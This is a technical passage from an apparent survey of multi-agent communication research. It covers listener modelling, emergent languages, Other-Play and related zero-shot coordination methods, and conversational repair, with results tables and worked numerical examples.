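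Changing the details made less difference. The fixed model scored 39.3% when it was based on a single listener and 44.3% after fine-tuning. The adaptive model still scored 56.1% with one inner step instead of five. Its predictions became more accurate during a session, so it adapted to individuals. But it had also trained on 80 varied listeners, which could have made it a better model of strangers even before the first response. Zhu and colleagues report success rates only as session averages, which combine the two effects.

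The other task used a simulated household. If the speaker tells a robot to cool a wine bottle and the robot goes to the microwave, the speaker should infer that the robot does not understand "cool" and say "walk to the fridge" instead. Instructions had four levels, from the whole task down to single actions, and each of the 50 listeners had trained on a different mixture of levels. The cost of an instruction doubled with each level, from 2 for the most abstract to 16 for the most detailed. At κ = 1, the speaker therefore prefers the most abstract instruction unless the next level makes the right action more than e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely.

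With κ at 0, 1 or 2, the speaker scored more points at a lower cost than speakers that chose the level at random. At κ = 10, it mostly gave whole-task instructions and had no significant advantage. Random choice is a weak baseline, though, because all the listeners could follow the most detailed instructions, and a speaker with no listener model could have used those every time. The benefit of the listener model in this task is that the speaker can say less when the listener needs less detail.

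### Steering a speaker while it composes

Ranking finished messages only works if a good one is among them. Takmaz and colleagues (2023), in *Speaking the Language of Your Listener*, used the listener model to change the message itself. Their speaker had learned to describe photographs from five domains: appliances, food, indoor scenes, outdoor scenes and vehicles. Each listener was trained on only one domain. Given a human description and six photographs, the listeners picked the right photograph 83% of the time in their own domain and 19% of the time in other domains, barely above the 17% expected from guessing.

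The speaker composes a description from an internal state h, a list of numbers that encodes the photographs. A network called the simulator predicts which photograph the listener would choose. If that is not the photograph being described, the program works backwards from the error to adjust h, and the speaker composes again. This continues until the simulator predicts the correct choice or the program reaches its limit on attempts. The speaker's weights never change, so adapting to one listener does not damage what it has learned.

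| Simulator | Listener knows the domain | Listener does not |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.3% | 19.1% |
| Predicts a listener who knows everything the speaker knows | 65.1% | 19.1% |
| Predicts a listener who knows one domain | 71.8% | 26.7% |

Simulating a generic listener made descriptions clearer to listeners who already knew the domain, but those who didn't know it benefited only when the simulator represented their own limits. For a listener who knew only food, the speaker described a pink food truck as "pink donuts". With adaptation, h carried less information about the photograph's domain and more about the listener's. After three adjustments, a simple classifier could identify the listener's domain from h almost perfectly.

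An accuracy of 26.7% is still low, even though the simulator had correctly predicted about 73% of the listener's choices outside the listener's domain. If it had stayed that accurate during the search, with its errors spread evenly over the wrong photographs, about three quarters of the messages that passed its check would have worked. Either the search often ended without a message that passed, or it found messages that passed only because the simulator's predictions were wrong. The second is a general risk of revising a message until it passes a model's check, because the search can select messages that the model misjudges. One adapted description was "must bookshelves in the salad?", and Takmaz and colleagues warn that people may not understand such sentences even if artificial listeners do.

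Takmaz and colleagues trained a separate simulator for each type of listener beforehand and told the speaker which one to use, so the speaker learned nothing during the exchange.

### Reasoning while a language develops

The speakers so far used human languages, but in *Emergence of Pragmatics from Referential Game between Theory of Mind Agents*, Yuan, Fu and colleagues (2020) had a teacher and a student develop their own signals while the teacher modelled the student's beliefs. The teacher keeps an estimate of how likely the student thinks each candidate is to be the target. Before sending a message, it predicts how every possible message would change the student's belief. It then favours messages with higher expected reward, which is the chance that the student picks the target minus any penalty for the message.

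The two agents never learn at the same time. The teacher first adapts to a fixed student, then the student adapts to the fixed teacher, and they repeat this for three phases. Suppose the candidates are a blue sphere, a red sphere and a blue cone:

- The teacher learns to send "red" for the red sphere and "cone" for the cone, because those words fit nothing else.
- The student then learns that "blue" means the blue sphere, because the teacher would have said "cone" for the other blue object.
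- In the next phase, the teacher can rely on this and send "blue" with confidence.

Each round of training serves as one step in the speaker-listener recursion, so the agents get some of the benefit of deeper reasoning while nesting beliefs at most one level deep.

Yuan and colleagues tested the agents on sets of numbers and on images of 3D objects, with one message per game. They compared them with their own versions of two earlier designs by Lazaridou and colleagues. The first figure in each cell is the accuracy over all games, and the second is for the tenth of games where the distractors were most like the target:

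| Teacher | Numbers, 4 candidates | Numbers, 7 candidates | Objects, 4 candidates | Objects, 7 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sees only the target | 79% / 79% | 64% / 67% | 87% / 87% | 77% / 77% |
| Sees all candidates | 97% / 92% | 81% / 66% | 97% / 88% | 88% / 68% |
| Also predicts the student's belief | 99% / 98% | 93% / 88% | 99.6% / 99% | 97% / 94% |

Predicting the student's belief helped most with seven similar candidates, where accuracy rose by 22 points for numbers and 26 for objects. But the agents in the last row also trained differently and developed a different code, so the table does not show how much of the gain came from reasoning.

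Another test gives some indication. Yuan and colleagues first taught all the agents an understandable code in which each message named an attribute, such as "blue", and then let them adapt to each other. They tested them on new targets:

| Teacher | Accuracy, 4 candidates | Accuracy, 7 candidates | Messages true of the target, 4 candidates | Messages true of the target, 7 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
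| Sees all candidates | 97.0% | 88.8% | 74.5% | 79.1% |
| Also predicts the student's belief | 98.6% | 87.9% | 98.8% | 98.1% |

When both pairs started from a good code, belief modelling made almost no difference to accuracy. It mainly kept the words' meanings stable. The pair without it often succeeded with messages that were false of the target, which would mislead anyone who had learned the original code. Yuan and colleagues credit the stability partly to the alternating training, because each agent adapts to a partner that isn't changing.

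The method also requires the student to send its actual belief back to the teacher after every training message, which is more cooperation than a stranger would offer. In testing, the teacher has to rely on its own prediction of that belief.

### Reasoning on top of a finished code

In *Incorporating Pragmatic Reasoning Communication into Emergent Language*, Kang, Wang and de Melo isolated the effect of reasoning by training a code, freezing it and adding reasoning only during the test. Their agents learned five-symbol messages for coloured objects over a million games with two candidates each. The code mostly described colour, so it worked badly when the candidates had similar colours. About 200 of the 1,000 test objects fell into this harder set.

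| Reasoning at test time | All games | Similar colours |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.1% | 53.0% |
| Speaker models the listener | 90.6% | 55.6% |
| Rational Speech Act recursion | 90.7% | 55.1% |
| Iterated best response | 95.6% | 80.6% |
| Joint search over pairs of strategies | 98.8% | 94.0% |

In the last method, both agents list the pairs of speaker and listener strategies that let the listener identify every candidate and that neither agent would want to change. A message is safe to use if it stands for the same candidate in all of those pairs.

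The networks are the same in every row, so all of these gains come from reasoning. It works by exploiting small differences that the trained agents had ignored. Suppose the candidates are yellow and white, and two messages, x and y, have these probabilities:

| | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker sends it for yellow | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Speaker sends it for white | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Listener picks white on receiving it | 0.45 | 0.48 |

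Without reasoning, each agent takes its most likely option. The speaker sends x for both colours and the listener picks yellow after either message, so they succeed half the time. A speaker that models the listener cannot improve on this, because neither message changes the listener's choice.

In iterated best response, the speaker multiplies its own probability for each message by the listener's chance of choosing correctly, then sends the message with the highest score. For white, x scores 0.51 × 0.45 = 0.230 and y scores 0.49 × 0.48 = 0.235, so the speaker sends y. For yellow, x scores much higher. A listener that reproduces this calculation can infer that y means white, and the pair always succeeds. If both agents instead choose in proportion to their scores, as in the Rational Speech Act model with λ = 1, the difference stays small and they succeed only about 55% of the time. The real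 agents did something similar. They had used the message "okccc" for almost all yellow and white objects, and with joint reasoning the speaker began to send "okdcc" for some white ones.

With margins this small, a slight error in the speaker's model of its listener can change its choice. In the worked example, the speaker would switch back to x if it estimated the listener's 0.48 as 0.46. For the results in the table, each agent reasoned with an exact copy of its partner's network. Kang and colleagues also had each agent train its own imitation of the partner. The imitations were about 97% similar to the originals, but success on similar colours fell from 80.6% to 68.6% with iterated best response and from 94.0% to 69.9% with the joint search. These drops removed 43% and 59% of the gains from reasoning, respectively.

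Their other experiment, in the strategy game StarCraft II, improved the code instead. Allied units share summaries of what they have observed, and some of the data gets lost. Kang and colleagues had each unit send only the difference between its summary f and the value its allies would expect:

s(f) = f − E(f).

The receiver adds E(f) back, so it still has the expected value when part of a message is lost. The more data was lost, the more teams using this rule outperformed teams using the original messages. The units did not have to work out what an ally would understand, because the designers fixed the rule for both sides in advance.

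### Drawings that others can recognise

An agent can also use itself as the listener model by checking what it would take its own message to mean. In *Visual Theory of Mind Enables the Invention of Proto-Writing*, Spiegel, Gelfond and Konidaris (2025) tried this with agents that communicate by drawing. Ten agents first learned to recognise photographs of ten things, such as spiders, bicycles and palm trees, and then had to communicate those things with drawings made of three curves.

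Let f_r(s) be how strongly drawing s triggers an agent's recogniser for r. The sender makes up to ten drawings and sends the one with the highest value of

f_r(s) / Σ_(j≠r) f_j(s),

which is the drawing that looks most like r and least like anything else. The receiver applies Bayes' rule to this and multiplies by a weight for each possible meaning, 1/(average of f_r over drawings). The weight matters because crude drawings are more easily mistaken for some things than for others. To one agent, the early scribbles rarely looked like palm trees and often looked like spiders.

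For example, if the average scribble scores 0.3 for spider and 0.02 for palm tree, the weights are 3.3 and 50. A new drawing scores 0.3 for spider and 0.1 for palm tree. Its spider score is higher but only average, while its palm-tree score is five times the average. If these are the only two meanings and both are equally common, the sender's formula gives 0.3/0.1 for spider and 0.1/0.3 for palm tree, before scaling to add up to 1 over all drawings. Multiplying by the weights gives about 10 for spider and 17 for palm tree, so the receiver picks the palm tree.

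With this reasoning, the agents could communicate about half of the meanings almost immediately, and their success rate was high after 300 rounds of training. Agents that treated drawings like any other image, and learned from reward alone, struggled for hundreds of rounds and ended up with abstract marks. Removing the weights made communication worse.

The early gain comes from reasoning, since the drawings worked before the agents had time to agree on a code. But it depends on the agents perceiving things similarly. They all had the same network design and had learned from the same kind of photographs, so each was a good model of the others. A robot that checked its signals with its own camera would gain nothing by doing so if its partner could see only shapes. The drawings also became more abstract as the agents grew used to each other, so a newcomer would have found the later ones harder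 to read.

### What true access to the partner's mind is worth

In the photograph game, consulting the real listener raised success from 58% to 91%. *Symmetric Machine Theory of Mind* (Sclar, Neubig and Bisk, 2022) measured the same kind of gap in a game where every agent speaks, listens and moves. Three or four agents on a grid each start with some pieces of information and earn rewards by exchanging them. They can see the whole grid but hear only their immediate neighbours, so they have to guess what the others have told each other out of earshot. An agent that has every piece can visit its base for a large reward, but the visit also makes it forget what it has collected.

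The agents differed in how they tracked the others' knowledge. One version assumed that nothing passed between agents it could not hear. Another assumed that those agents said whatever would help their neighbours most. A third learned to estimate the probability of each message. An "oracle" received the true knowledge of every agent. Averaged over the twelve combinations of grid size, number of agents and amount of information, the rewards per agent were:

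| Agent | Average reward |
|---|---|
| No memory | 22.6 |
| General-purpose memory | 24.4 |
| Assumes unheard agents said nothing | 31.7 |
| Assumes unheard agents said the most useful thing | 32.7 |
| Learned estimate of what they said | 23.2 |
| True knowledge of every agent | 44.8 |
| Hand-written routine, no learning | 64.0 |

Agents with true knowledge of their partners scored 12 points higher than agents with the best partner model, and agents using the learned estimate scored barely higher than those with no memory. Simple assumptions about partners worked better than a flexible model that the agents had to learn along with everything else.

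In the hand-written routine in the last row, all the agents meet in the middle, recite what they know, visit their bases and return. They don't model anyone's mind, yet they beat the oracle agents in most settings. The oracle agents knew what their partners knew but had not learned to use it well, so their score is not an upper limit. In one setting, agents using either of the simple assumptions also outscored the oracle, though results varied widely between runs. A better partner model helps directly when the agent only has to pick a message, as in the photograph game, but planning can be the greater obstacle when the agent also has to decide where to go and whom to meet.

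### Listeners unlike those in training

The main objection to learned listener models is that they may fit only the kinds of listener that appeared in training. In the robot example, the model adapted quickly because training had included both codes. If every training listener had used A's code, training might have ended at u = 1 and v = 5, where the model gives B a 99.3% chance of driving on blue. When B takes the detour, the same update lowers this only to 99.1%, and A keeps flashing blue.

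The evidence from Zhu and colleagues does not refute the objection. Their test listeners were new individuals, but they came from the same generator as the training listeners, with the same network design and ten languages. The listeners differed in which words they knew, not in what the words meant, so the speaker never met a listener for whom "dog" meant cat. It could succeed by finding a language that the listener understood. Zhu and colleagues prove that the speaker's choices approach the best available as the listener model's prediction error goes to zero, but that error is an average over the training listeners.

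Later work on new partners mostly concerns actions rather than messages. Training with varied partners seems to help. *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (2025) tested agents in the cooking game Overcooked with unfamiliar partners. Agents with memory delivered an average of 9.43 soups per episode after training with partners of varied skill, and 5.8 after training with only one partner. Agents without memory delivered 1.08. None of the agents had a separate partner model, so varied training partners and memory were enough for some adaptation.

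Training with varied partners may not be enough, because an agent can settle on one compromise strategy for all of them. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) describes this problem and reviews methods that choose a strategy according to the partner's recent behaviour. *MetaMind* (2026) reports better results than earlier methods when an agent from another training run replaces one member of a trained StarCraft team. The replacement has different habits, although the same program produced it.

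A stricter test is to train a speaker with a listener model and then have it speak to people. In *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze*, Wright and Suhr (2026) trained a network to predict gaze, using nearly 17,000 recordings of where people looked while they heard an object in a photograph described. They then used its predictions to train a vision-language model as a speaker. One of their training rules rewards only the words up to the point where the predicted gaze first reaches the target, plus the decision to stop. If the predicted gaze first reaches a dog at the word "dog", "brown dog" earns the full reward, and adding "on the sofa" earns nothing more.

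With human listeners, this training raised success from 75.2% to as much as 80.0% and cut descriptions from 15.4 words to as few as 4.0. Training with a listener model that only picked the target at the end raised success to as much as 86%, but lengthened descriptions to as many as 24.4 words. A learned listener model can therefore carry over to real people. But Wright and Suhr modelled a typical viewer, and their speaker does not adapt to the person it is talking to.

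People can differ greatly in what they get from the same message. Ekpo, Vijay and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery*, collected 446 requests for help that people had written on behalf of a robot, and gave them to listeners in an online game. Listeners who saw labels for the relevant controls, parts or rooms succeeded 76.2% of the time, compared with 47.9% for those without labels, even though the writers knew that some listeners might lack them. In a separate round with requests written by language models, the rates were 73.9% and 57.5%.

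In one task, listeners had to connect parts with invented names such as "Vornak". Listeners who saw no labels tended to succeed more often when the request also described the part's colour or shape. A good listener model should lead a speaker to add such descriptions. Ekpo and colleagues point out that earlier robots chose their requests with a single listener model, and that Takmaz and colleagues only simulated differences between listeners. Ekpo and colleagues' own game allows one request and no follow-up, so it can test a speaker's first guess about a person but not how well the speaker learns from the reply.

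## Training methods that make meanings less arbitrary

A listener model learns from a partner's replies, but at a first meeting there are none. Designers can instead change how agents train, so that agents from separate training runs interpret signals compatibly from the start. Succeeding with a new partner without a chance to adapt is called zero-shot coordination. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, treat it as a problem for designers. For example, several firms might build self-driving cars that will meet on the road. The firms can agree on a training method in advance, but each trains its cars alone, so they must choose a method that will let the cars coordinate when they first meet.

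### Other-Play

Hu and colleagues begin with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten identical levers and earn a point if they choose the same one. They can only guess, so they match a tenth of the time. If one lever is worth 0.9 points instead of 1, agents trained together still settle on one of the other nine, but agents from different training runs match only a ninth of the time, for an average score of 0.11. The 0.9 lever is the only one that stands out in the description of the game. Strangers who both pull it score 0.9 every time, but agents trained to maximise their score with their training partner would never choose it.

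Their method, Other-Play, finds this lever by shuffling labels during training. Let Φ be the set of relabellings that leave the game unchanged. Swapping two of the full-value levers qualifies, but swapping one of them with the 0.9 lever does not. In each practice game, the program draws a relabelling φ from Φ at random and applies it to one player's policy. Training then maximises

E_{φ∼Φ} J(π¹, φ(π²)),

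where π¹ and π² are the two players' policies and J is the return they earn together. If both players settle on lever 3, the relabelling moves one player's choice to any of the nine full-value levers with equal probability, so they average 0.11 in training too. The 0.9 lever always stays where it is. Hu and colleagues prove that if labels have no shared meaning, no designer can gain by abandoning Other-Play while the others use it, and that no other stable choice of methods pays more.

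They tested Other-Play on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. Players build a stack from 1 to 5 in each of five colours, for up to 25 points, and the game ends early after three wrongly played cards. A player can use a turn to give a hint, which identifies all the partner's cards of one colour or one number. Hints are always true, but agents can also give them arbitrary meanings. One self-play agent hinted a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", while an agent from another run took that hint to mean "play your second card". The rules treat all colours alike, so Φ contains the 5! = 120 ways of relabelling them.

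For each method, Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with four network designs and paired them with each other. Some agents also had to predict whether each of their cards was playable, discardable or unknown.

| Training | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play only | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| With Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| With card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| With both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

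Other-Play raised scores with strangers by almost 13 points and lowered scores with training partners by only 0.04. Card prediction alone helped even more, probably because it led agents to act on facts about the cards. Some private codes survived Other-Play's shuffling of the colours. The agent that did worst with other Other-Play agents used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", which works however the colours are shuffled.

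Hu and colleagues also had 20 members of a board game club play one game with their best Other-Play agent and one with an earlier self-play agent. People averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and lost all three lives in 45% of games. With the self-play agent, they averaged 9.15 points and lost all three lives in 85% of games. The self-play agent had scored 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed only in their random seed. Cross-play between such similar agents can therefore greatly overstate how well an agent will do with people.

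### When all signals are interchangeable

Other-Play prevents the two warehouse robots from communicating through the colour of the light. Because blue and yellow are interchangeable, the program swaps them at random before B sees the light. Whatever A flashes, B is equally likely to see either colour, so its best policy is to ignore the light and guess the more common state of the aisle. If the states are equally common, B is right half the time. Two agents with no prior contact could not do better, since with k equally likely states and arbitrary codes they succeed 1/k of the time on average.

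Something has to make one code better than its mirror image. Suppose the aisle is clear 80% of the time, and the robots can use a short flash that takes 0.1 units of energy or a long one that takes 0.3. Using the short flash for "clear" takes 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.14 units on average, and the reverse code takes 0.26. For states with probabilities p₁ > p₂ and signals with costs c₁ < c₂, the better code saves

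(p₁ − p₂)(c₂ − c₁).

The saving is zero if the states are equally common or the signals equally costly, so breaking the tie requires both differences.

Bullard, Kiela and colleagues (2021) built a referential game on this principle in *Quasi-Equivalence Discovery for Zero-Shot Emergent Communication*. The game has five goals, and the r-th most common occurs with probability proportional to 1/r, so the most common comes up 44% of the time. The sender signals by choosing one of 17 actions. One action takes the least energy, and the other 16 fall into four groups of four, with every action in a group taking the same energy. Agents trained together might use only one action from a group, leaving an agent they haven't trained with to guess about the other three.

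Other-Play would solve this if someone listed the interchangeable actions for it, but finding all the symmetries of an environment is computationally hard in general. Quasi-Equivalence Discovery infers the ones it needs from trained agents:

1. Train several pairs separately.
2. For every two pairs, search for a relabelling that turns one pair's policy into the other's.
3. If the match is close enough, add the relabelling to Φ.
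4. Train new pairs with Other-Play on the enlarged Φ, and repeat until cross-play is as good as self-play.

The scores give the average probability that the receiver assigns to the right goal:

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.95 | 0.24 |
| Self-play, best tenth of policies only | 0.96 | 0.57 |
| Other-Play, given the symmetries | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Quasi-Equivalence Discovery | 0.93 | 0.93 |

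The cross-play score fell to 0.20, the level of guessing, when Bullard and colleagues made all goals equally common. It was 0.27 when they kept the unequal goals but made signals free. The method also depends on well-trained policies, because a poor one can suggest a false equivalence, so Bullard and colleagues kept only the best tenth of their policies.

More realistic signals make the efficient code much harder to find. In *Exploring Zero-Shot Emergent Communication in Embodied Multi-Agent Populations* (Bullard, Meier and colleagues, 2020), simulated bodies communicated ten meanings by moving their joints. An observer learned from one set of trained bodies and then interpreted the gestures of others. Even when it received the energy of each gesture directly, it was right only about 34% of the time, the same as if it had always guessed the most common meaning. The best training procedure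 raised its accuracy to 61%. In that procedure, the senders first learned to use little energy for each meaning. Their training partners then saw the whole gesture, while the outside observer still saw only its energy.

The formula for the saving suggests one reason for the difficulty. With frequencies proportional to 1/r, the ninth and tenth meanings differ in frequency by only 0.4 percentage points, so training rewards the right order only slightly more than the wrong one. The method also assumes that both parties face the same costs and frequencies. A robot trained in a warehouse where most aisles are blocked would use the short flash for "blocked", and would misread every signal from a robot trained where most are clear.

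### Relabellings that preserve the score

Other-Play covers only relabellings that leave the rules of the game unchanged, so codes like "any colour means the fifth card" can slip through. Muglich, Forkel and colleagues (2025), in *Expected Return Symmetries*, enlarge the set. They admit any relabelling of actions and observations that turns each of the best self-play policies into another equally good one, even if the game itself would change. (The policies must occasionally try every action, so that the relabelling has to make sense in unusual situations too.)

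In the simplest example, two players earn a point if they choose the same action. The point arrives immediately if both choose 0 and a step later if both choose 1. This delay makes the two actions different under the rules, so ordinary Other-Play does not swap them. But both conventions earn the same total, and separately trained pairs could settle on either. The wider set of symmetries includes the swap, so training with it prepares an agent for both conventions.

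Φ can be too small or too large. If it contains only the identity, Other-Play becomes self-play. If it contains every possible transformation of policies, most of the agent's partners are incompetent, and it learns the best response to a random player. Muglich and colleagues try to choose a Φ that gives the agent many different partners who are all competent.

Each of their agents first trains several self-play policies and freezes them. It then searches for relabellings under which those policies still score well, keeps the best few and uses them for Other-Play. In Hanabi, the agents kept 11 relabellings each, and nobody told them that colours were interchangeable. They averaged 21.64 in cross-play, compared with 8.61 for agents that used all 120 colour relabellings and 4.02 for self-play agents. Self-play scores were almost equal, between 23.7 and 24.0. (The underlying learning algorithm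 was not the one Hu and colleagues used, so the Other-Play scores in the two studies are not directly comparable.)

In Overcooked V2, a version of the cooking game with more hidden information, the same approach raised agents' scores with strangers (cross-play) from 6.7 to 15.8 but cut their scores with their own partners (self-play) from 162 to 28. The gap narrowed mainly because of the drop in self-play.

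A game with levers shows which conventions relabelling can settle. Two agents choose among three levers in each of two rounds, scoring 1 for each match and seeing each other's first choice. They match a third of the time in the first round. If they match, both repeat their choice, and if they don't, both move to the lever neither used, so they always match in the second round and average 4/3 in total. With only two levers, no lever is unused after a mismatch, and after a match they could both repeat or both switch. Swapping the levers' labels changes neither of these conventions, so one agent can learn to repeat while a stranger learns to switch. Muglich and colleagues acknowledge that their wider set does not fix this either.

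### Starting from a fixed policy

Arbitrary codes arise because sender and receiver adjust to each other. Off-belief learning, which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021, prevents such codes by fixing what a receiver may infer from an action. The agent learns a new policy π₁ by assuming that every action so far came from a fixed base policy π₀ and that everyone will follow π₁ from now on. If π₀ chooses at random among legal actions, a Hanabi hint conveys only the fact it states. A hint of one colour cannot come to mean "discard your first card", because a random player would not have used it that way.

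Agents can still communicate well in the two-face example, where "glasses" fits both faces and "hat" fits only B. If the base speaker picks at random among true words, a listener who hears "glasses" gives A a probability of 2/3 and picks it. "Hat" can only mean B. The speaker knows the listener will choose this way, so it says "glasses" for A and "hat" for B, and the listener always picks the right face. Any other pair of agents that starts from the same base speaker arrives at the same code.

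Designers can then use π₁ as the base for a second level, and so on. Each level adds one controlled step of inference about why a partner acted, much as the speaker and listener formulas build up from a literal listener.

K-level training also starts from a random player, but each level learns only to respond to the level below. The level-one listener is the same as before. The level-one speaker trains with a listener who picks faces at random, so the speaker has no reason to prefer "hat" for B. If it uses both true words equally often, two level-one agents succeed only 75% of the time. The level-two speaker trains with the level-one listener and learns to say "hat".

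Before they developed Other-Play, Hu and colleagues trained Hanabi agents in levels, each for a partner one level below. Over ten levels, the best cross-play score was 6.87 at level nine, and it dropped to 2.05 at level ten. They tested agents with others at the same level, and this mismatch with training may explain part of the failure. The warehouse robots also failed when both reasoned to the same order. A cognitive hierarchy, where each agent trains with a mixture of all lower levels, reached only 2.48 in five levels and took several days.

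The poor scores came from how the researchers had trained the levels. Cui and colleagues trained all the levels at the same time instead of one after another and got competitive results with unfamiliar partners (*K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, 2021). Training one more agent to respond to the levels as a group improved the results further.

These methods need actions that already mean something under the random base. If a robot flashes blue or yellow at random, its partner learns nothing about the aisle from the light. The partner therefore ignores it, and no sender at any level has a reason to use it. Bullard and colleagues argue that cognitive hierarchies and the Rational Speech Act model would both fail in their energy game for this reason. Muglich and colleagues note that off-belief learning fails in the three-lever game. An agent that assumes its partner's earlier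 choice was random learns nothing from it, so it keeps choosing at random instead of moving to the unused lever.

### Larger populations

Another approach is to train each agent with many partners, so that it can't rely on the habits of one. In Kim's drawing game, agents that had practised only with themselves could rarely interpret strangers' sketches. Kim also trained 16 separate groups at each of several sizes and had members of different groups communicate:

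| Images | Group size | Success within group when training stopped | Success between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1 | 95% | 22.9% |
| Handwritten digits | 256 | 95% | 89.8% |
| Small photographs | 1 | 60% | 15.7% |
| Small photographs | 64 | 60% | 46.0% |

For digits, the median pairing of the largest groups succeeded 97.4% of the time, so a minority of bad pairings pulled the average down. Bigger networks did not produce a comparable gain. Training time grew roughly in proportion to group size, although the number of possible partnerships grew with the square of group size. This suggests that agents learned general ways of drawing rather than a separate code for each partner.

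Both senders and receivers needed varied partners. Success with unfamiliar partners rose much more slowly when many senders trained with one receiver, or one sender with many receivers, probably because everyone could adapt to the single agent's quirks.

Kim also compared the sketches with reference drawings that a program had optimised to resemble the images without any communication. Larger groups produced sketches closer to the references, and agents whose sketches were closer to the references did better with unfamiliar agents. The correlation between distance from the references and success ranged from −0.50 to −0.74. The sketches still looked highly abstract to people.

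Resemblance between signals and their meanings probably explains much of this effect. In a group of three or more agents who all play each other, each agent has to interpret signals the way it sends them. But if the signals are arbitrary, the whole group could swap blue and yellow and do equally well. Adding members does not remove that symmetry, so two large groups would still agree only by chance. *AI agents in the wild spontaneously develop shared vocabularies* (Price et al., 2026) reports the same problem among recent AI agents. In follow-up experiments to a study of 2.6 million messages, agents coined labels for objects with no distinguishing features, and independent populations settled on different labels.

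Populations can also score well by avoiding ambiguous signals. Hu and colleagues trained two populations of four Hanabi agents. Agents scored 23.5 with partners from their own population and about 20 with partners from the other. The two populations interpreted colour hints very differently, but they gave these hints so rarely that the disagreement lowered their scores only a little.

### Shared words, private concepts

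Agents that can learn together have other ways to align their signals. In an approach from 2023, *Learning Multi-Agent Communication with Contrastive Learning* (Lo, Foerster and colleagues) treats messages as partial views of the same situation, like photographs of one object from several angles. Messages are lists of numbers. Each agent learns to make its messages similar to those that teammates send at about the same time in the same game, and different from messages in other games. For a message m, the loss is

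−(1/|H|) Σ_{h∈H} log [exp(m·h/η) / Σ_{k∈K} exp(m·k/η)],

where H contains the messages from the same game within a few steps, K contains all other messages in the batch, and η controls how sharply the loss separates them. The product m·h is large when two messages point in the same direction.

Lo and colleagues tested this in three games. In one, three agents had to find a goal on a grid, and each could see only a three-by-three area. Their agents learned faster and performed better than agents whose messages encoded only what each one saw. Different agents also sent more similar messages when they saw the same thing.

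However, the loss does not make one team's code match another's, because it depends only on the products between messages. Rotating all of a team's messages by the same angle leaves those products unchanged. Two teams could therefore both reach the lowest loss with codes that point in different directions. Something else, such as the network design or the task, would have to favour one direction for the teams to understand each other.

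Agents with different sensors cannot always aim for identical meanings. In *Emergence of Linguistic Conventions in Multi-Agent Systems Through Situated Communicative Interactions*, Botoko Ekila studies agents that share word forms but each keep their own meanings for them. Suppose robots A and B have thermometers, and B's reads 5 degrees too high. If A sends the raw reading "30", B will look for an object that it measures at 30 and choose one that is too cool. If they instead learn a word for objects near 30 degrees, A can associate it with readings around 30 and B with readings around 35. They can then pick out the same objects without knowing each other's readings.

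*Decentralised Emergence of Robust and Adaptive Linguistic Conventions* (Botoko Ekila, Nevens and colleagues, 2024) describes a method in which agents build such vocabularies through conversations in pairs. Each agent forms concepts from its own sensor data, yet the population's concepts stay compatible enough for communication. The method can cope with noisy, uncalibrated and even broken sensors.

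Researchers at the same two universities published a larger study in 2026, which the journalist 张 (2026) describes in *没有人类教授语言，没有预设交流规则，AI智能体可自发形成一套词汇体系*. Agents started with no words, invented them as needed, and changed the words or the underlying concepts depending on whether communication succeeded. The researchers tested the method on 37 datasets, including wine chemistry, NASA's records of planets outside the solar system, and images of birds and faces. Each word is linked to a typical pattern of sensor readings, so people can inspect what it means to a given agent.

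Unlike relabelling, this method handles differences in perception. But the agents need repeated contact to build the vocabulary, so the method doesn't provide zero-shot coordination. A newcomer would have to learn the words, and two isolated populations could coin different ones.

### The price of being understood by strangers

A code that strangers can understand may convey less information. Suppose the aisle is clear 60% of the time, blocked 30% and wet 10%. The robots can send one short flash or two equally long flashes, one blue and one yellow. A pair trained by self-play uses the short flash for "clear" and gives each long flash its own meaning, so it always succeeds. When one of these robots is paired with a stranger, the meanings of the long flashes match half the time and are reversed otherwise, so the average success rate is 0.6 + 0.4/2 = 80%.

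Other-Play treats blue and yellow as interchangeable. The receiver interprets both as "blocked", the more common of the two remaining states, and succeeds 90% of the time with both training partners and strangers. In this example, Other-Play is worthwhile only if the robot meets strangers more than half the time. The performance loss was negligible in Hanabi and severe in Overcooked V2, so it has to be measured for each task.

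The other drawback is that partners must have trained compatibly. An agent that pulls the 0.9 lever earns nothing with a self-play partner, who always pulls one of the others. If a fraction q of partners use Other-Play and the rest use self-play, the 0.9 lever earns 0.9q on average, while a full-value lever chosen at random earns (1 − q)/9. Other-Play is better once q exceeds about 11%. The threshold is this low only because the lever game offers such a clear alternative to guessing.

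People have not trained with Other-Play, and they give labels meanings that it ignores. A driver expects red to mean "stop", but an agent that treats red and green as interchangeable cannot use that expectation. The Other-Play agent did better with the board game players because it had fewer private codes, even though it had not learned theirs.

An agent can use different codes with different partners. It could start with distinctions that any stranger can interpret, such as short and long flashes, and give colour a meaning once it has evidence of how that partner interprets blue and yellow.

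## Testing, translating and repairing meanings

To learn how its partner interprets blue and yellow, an agent can ask what a message meant, test the partner on examples that both can see, or try different interpretations until one works. These methods replace some of the inference about a partner's mind, including the distributions over distributions that make nested uncertainty so computationally demanding.

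### Asking for clarification

Linguists use the term "repair" for pausing a conversation to fix a problem of speaking, hearing or understanding. According to *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection*, a survey of twelve languages found that speakers start a repair about once every 1.4 minutes on average. The survey, *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems*, argues that repair depends on theory of mind, because people have to notice gaps between what they and others know, and on cooperation, because both parties have to put their current activity on hold.

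Van Arkel and colleagues compared repair with recursive reasoning in simulations and a complexity analysis. They measured how often agents succeeded, how much they computed and how long their exchanges lasted. They found that repair required less computation but made exchanges longer, and that efficiency depended heavily on the details of the repair mechanism.

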